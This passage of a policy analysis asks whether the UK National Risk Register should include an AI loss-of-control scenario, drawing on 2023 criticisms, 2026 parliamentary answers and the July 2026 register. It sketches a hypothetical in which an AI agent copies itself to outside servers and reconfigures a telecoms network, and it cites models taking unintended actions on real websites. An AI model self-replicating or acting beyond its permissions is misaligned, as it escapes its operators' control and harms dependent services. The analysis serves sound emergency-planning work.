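
But the government does not organise the register purely by consequence. In 2023 it included a failure of the electricity transmission system twice, once as an accident and once as a cyber attack, although both cause a blackout. Separating them makes sense because assessors estimate the likelihood of accidents and attacks by different methods, and after an attack engineers also have to remove the intruder before they can trust their systems again. So a cause can justify its own scenario if it changes how officials estimate the likelihood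 or what responders have to do.

Assessors can mostly account for cyber attacks carried out with AI in their existing estimate of attackers' capability. In November 2026, for example, the National Cyber Security Centre forecast AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years. The register assesses the likelihood of attacks over the same period, so the forecast is a reason to reassess the likelihood of those already listed. A separate entry for "AI cyber attacks" would count many of the same events twice.

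Loss of control is different, because there may be no attacker to identify or deter. Responders would have to work out what the AI system was doing and where it was running, then stop it without shutting down services that depended on it. Loss of control was not among the three harms that CLTR gave as examples in 2023, but the case for a separate scenario is stronger for it than for any of them.

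### Could officials define and score a loss of control?

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, analyse loss of control as a matter of degree. A method that needs a defined event can still assess a risk of this kind. Floods also vary by degree, and the department responsible chooses one severe but plausible flood to assess.

An emergency scenario for AI could describe an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) with access to a telecoms company's network. The agent copies itself to outside servers and changes the network's settings, and staff need three days to regain control. Such an event either happens within a given period or doesn't, and officials could estimate much of the harm from the existing telecoms scenario.

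The likelihood would be much harder to estimate. There are few past cases to count, as officials might for an accident, and it isn't clear what an attacker's "intent" would mean for an AI system. The five-year assessment period for risks with no malicious person involved would also be awkward, because AI changes at least as quickly as the threats that officials assess over two years.

AI could still be scored, because the method allows for low confidence and wide uncertainty, and the register already includes events that have never happened in the UK. In its comments on pandemics, CLTR argued that the government relied too heavily on past events and should also consider what was feasible. The same argument applies to AI.

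Officials finalised the 2023 assessment in autumn 2022, when they had little evidence to base a loss-of-control scenario on. Placing the scenario "under review", the category for risks that did not yet meet the entry criteria, would have been reasonable and would have committed somebody to looking at it again.

### The question in Parliament

In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the government whether it would include loss-of-control scenarios in the next National Risk Register. Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office on 25 February, in *Artificial Intelligence*, but did not say whether it would. He wrote that the government kept all the risks under review so that it had the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. He added that AI was already in the 2025 register as a chronic risk and in the Chronic Risks Analysis.

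According to Jarvis, the technology department's AI risk register covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" that could affect the UK, including loss-of-control scenarios.

Officials had already written scenarios for loss of control, which weakens the argument that it is too vague for one. Jarvis did not say whether those scenarios had likelihood or impact scores, so they may not meet the Register's standards. But if the obstacle was a lack of evidence or a failure to meet the entry criteria, he could have said so. He also did not say whether local planners could see the scenarios.

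A week later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) answered a related question for the technology department. He said the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including the possibility of "very rapid progress" with transformative effects on society and national security. That possibility is a reason to plan for AI emergencies early, even if AI is also a chronic risk.

### What changed in July 2026

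The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026, less than five months after Jarvis's answer. This edition replaced the *National Risk Register 2025*, which Jarvis had cited. Darren Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the update to Parliament.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) counts seven new risks, though that press release and the official guide name eight between them:

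- interference in the democratic process
- cyber attacks on data infrastructure
- cyber attacks on water infrastructure
- cyber attacks on police systems
- disruption to data infrastructure
- digital resilience failure
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

None of these is AI or loss of control. In its guide, the UK Government still gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, so AI's classification did not change between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

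The new entries do cover more of the harms that CLTR had named.

| CLTR's example | 2023 register | July 2026 register and guide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | ten scenarios for infrastructure, with no link to AI | three new scenarios; the guide describes how AI helps attackers |
| Disinformation | a harm that AI could increase, with no entry of its own | part of the new entry on interference in democracy |
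| Accidents | many scenarios, with no link to AI | a new entry for digital resilience failure, which the guide links to reliance on vulnerable technology |

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the entry on democracy includes "deterioration of the online information space", voter intimidation and the leaking of sensitive information. Officials have therefore managed to include at least some disinformation in the risk matrix, which they had not done in 2023.

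Digital resilience failure is also relevant to AI, although the government based the entry on an ordinary software fault, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine describes a scenario in which communications, emergency services, transport and financial systems fail. The risk has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 4 on the guide's grid. If a faulty AI system accidentally caused a similar failure, planners could use much of the same scenario.

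The government also gave a better reply to CLTR's objection than it had in 2023. It now requires the owners of acute risks to provide evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks such as AI "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate" emergencies. For AI-assisted attacks this is probably better than a separate scenario, because the department responsible for water, for example, has to consider AI when it assesses an attack on the water supply.

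However, the public scores show little of this work. Entry 11, the group of cyber attacks, scored 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact in 2023, and its scores are the same on the 2026 grid. The government itself says that AI made cyber attacks faster and more efficient over those three years, and made it easier for new attackers to start. The estimates may have risen within their bands, or averaging may have hidden a change.

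Averaging seems to affect the new entries too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that all three new cyber attacks were given a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact. These scores match those for entry 11, so they are probably the group's average. In the water scenario, an attacker disrupts supply to a large population and recovery takes several months. The government raised its impact score for an ordinary failure of water infrastructure to 5 in the same edition, so "moderate" probably understates the attack's impact.

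### Risks that happen together

CLTR also wanted the government to assess combinations of emergencies. Its example was an attack on a NATO member, cyber attacks on the UK's electricity and telecoms networks, and the release of a biological agent in London, all at the same time.

AI makes this point more important, because attackers could use the same AI tool against several targets at once. Suppose two attacks each have a 10% chance of happening within two years. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If they share a cause, and there is a 50% chance of the second attack when the first happens, the chance of both is 5%. The combined emergency is then five times as likely, but each attack still has a 10% chance and the same score.

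Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, told Parliament in March 2026 that the government encourages policy makers to look for linked and compound risks at every update. This encouragement is weaker than the requirement to provide evidence about chronic risks. The 2026 register contains eight "linked scenarios", but each seems to be a variant of a single risk. The grid has 13 entries with letters after their numbers, such as the three kinds of flood, and they belong to five risks. If one entry for each risk is the standalone version, eight remain.

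The House of Lords National Resilience Committee made much the same criticism in November 2026. In the summary of *Are we ready?*, it called current resilience plans "largely out of date" because they deal with one emergency at a time and not with several that coincide or set each other off. The committee wants the government to assess and test interconnected scenarios in the National Risk Register and in national exercises (Williams, *Are we ready?*, 2026). It also called for regular stress tests across sectors (House of Lords National Resilience Committee, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026).

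The committee did not single out AI in these recommendations. Its summary mentions AI once, quoting the Director of MI5, who said it was "supercharging" risks from cyber attacks to biological weapons. That supports treating AI as something that worsens several other risks. But Williams also reports a recommendation that the government add emerging threats to national risk assessments once it has identified them, rather than treat them as distant or hypothetical. Loss of control over AI counts as an identified threat, since officials already have scenarios for it.

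### Assessing vulnerability as well as likelihood

CLTR's proposal on vulnerability may be the most useful for AI. It noted that the government planned to look at vulnerability and preparedness when assessing chronic risks, and wanted the same for acute risks. CLTR suggested that these assessments should cover existing protections and how well they work, crisis plans, and the source and speed of the risk.

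Officials can do much of this without knowing how likely an emergency is. For example, they can check whether a water company could disconnect an AI agent and run its pumps by hand, even if nobody knows whether the chance of needing to is 0.1% or 5%.

The government has since measured one kind of vulnerability. In two pilot programmes, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses across 548 code repositories in 18 departments, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The total doesn't show how many weaknesses remain or how much harm an attacker could have done with those found.

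### Has an AI incident been serious enough?

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. These were discrete events that involved systems outside the company. But Anthropic called the impact minimal, so on its account the incidents would not reach an impact score of 1, which on the register's sample scale starts at one death or costs in the millions of pounds.

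The government's record of recent emergencies is of limited help here because it is incomplete. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office listed eight examples of events over the past year that had needed a response across government, including storms, terrorist attacks and a meningitis outbreak. None was an AI incident, but none was a cyber attack either, although the Security Minister's foreword to the same document mentions "several major cyber attacks".

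Annual totals don't answer the question either. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee puts the cost of recovering from cyber attacks at £14.7 billion a year, which would fall in one of the top two bands for economic cost if it came from a single event. But the figure covers many separate attacks, whether or not they involved AI.

Officials can write a scenario before a serious incident has happened. The Anthropic incidents matter mainly because they show that models can act in unintended ways on other organisations' systems. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a national emergency is.

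On 12 October, three days after Anthropic's report, Narayan, now Minister for AI, told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond "when AI agents cause serious harm", and that the government would set up a specialist capability for major incidents. Ministers were also considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect essential services against loss of control, and how organisations could report near misses. Such reports would give officials some of the data they lack for a likelihood score.

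*British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Lords committee thought the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needed and urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation.

The October announcement also weakens the argument that plans for common consequences are enough. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that the response would need new expertise and capabilities. Generators and stockpiles would still help people who had lost power or water, but they would not help contain the AI system.

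By October 2026, the government had loss-of-control scenarios in one register and had begun work on a response. That is a good case for including a scenario in the National Risk Register too, even with a very uncertain likelihood score, and a much better case than critics could have made in 2023. Narayan named several bodies that were working on the plans, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, but he did not mention the National Risk Register or say which department would lead the response to an incident.
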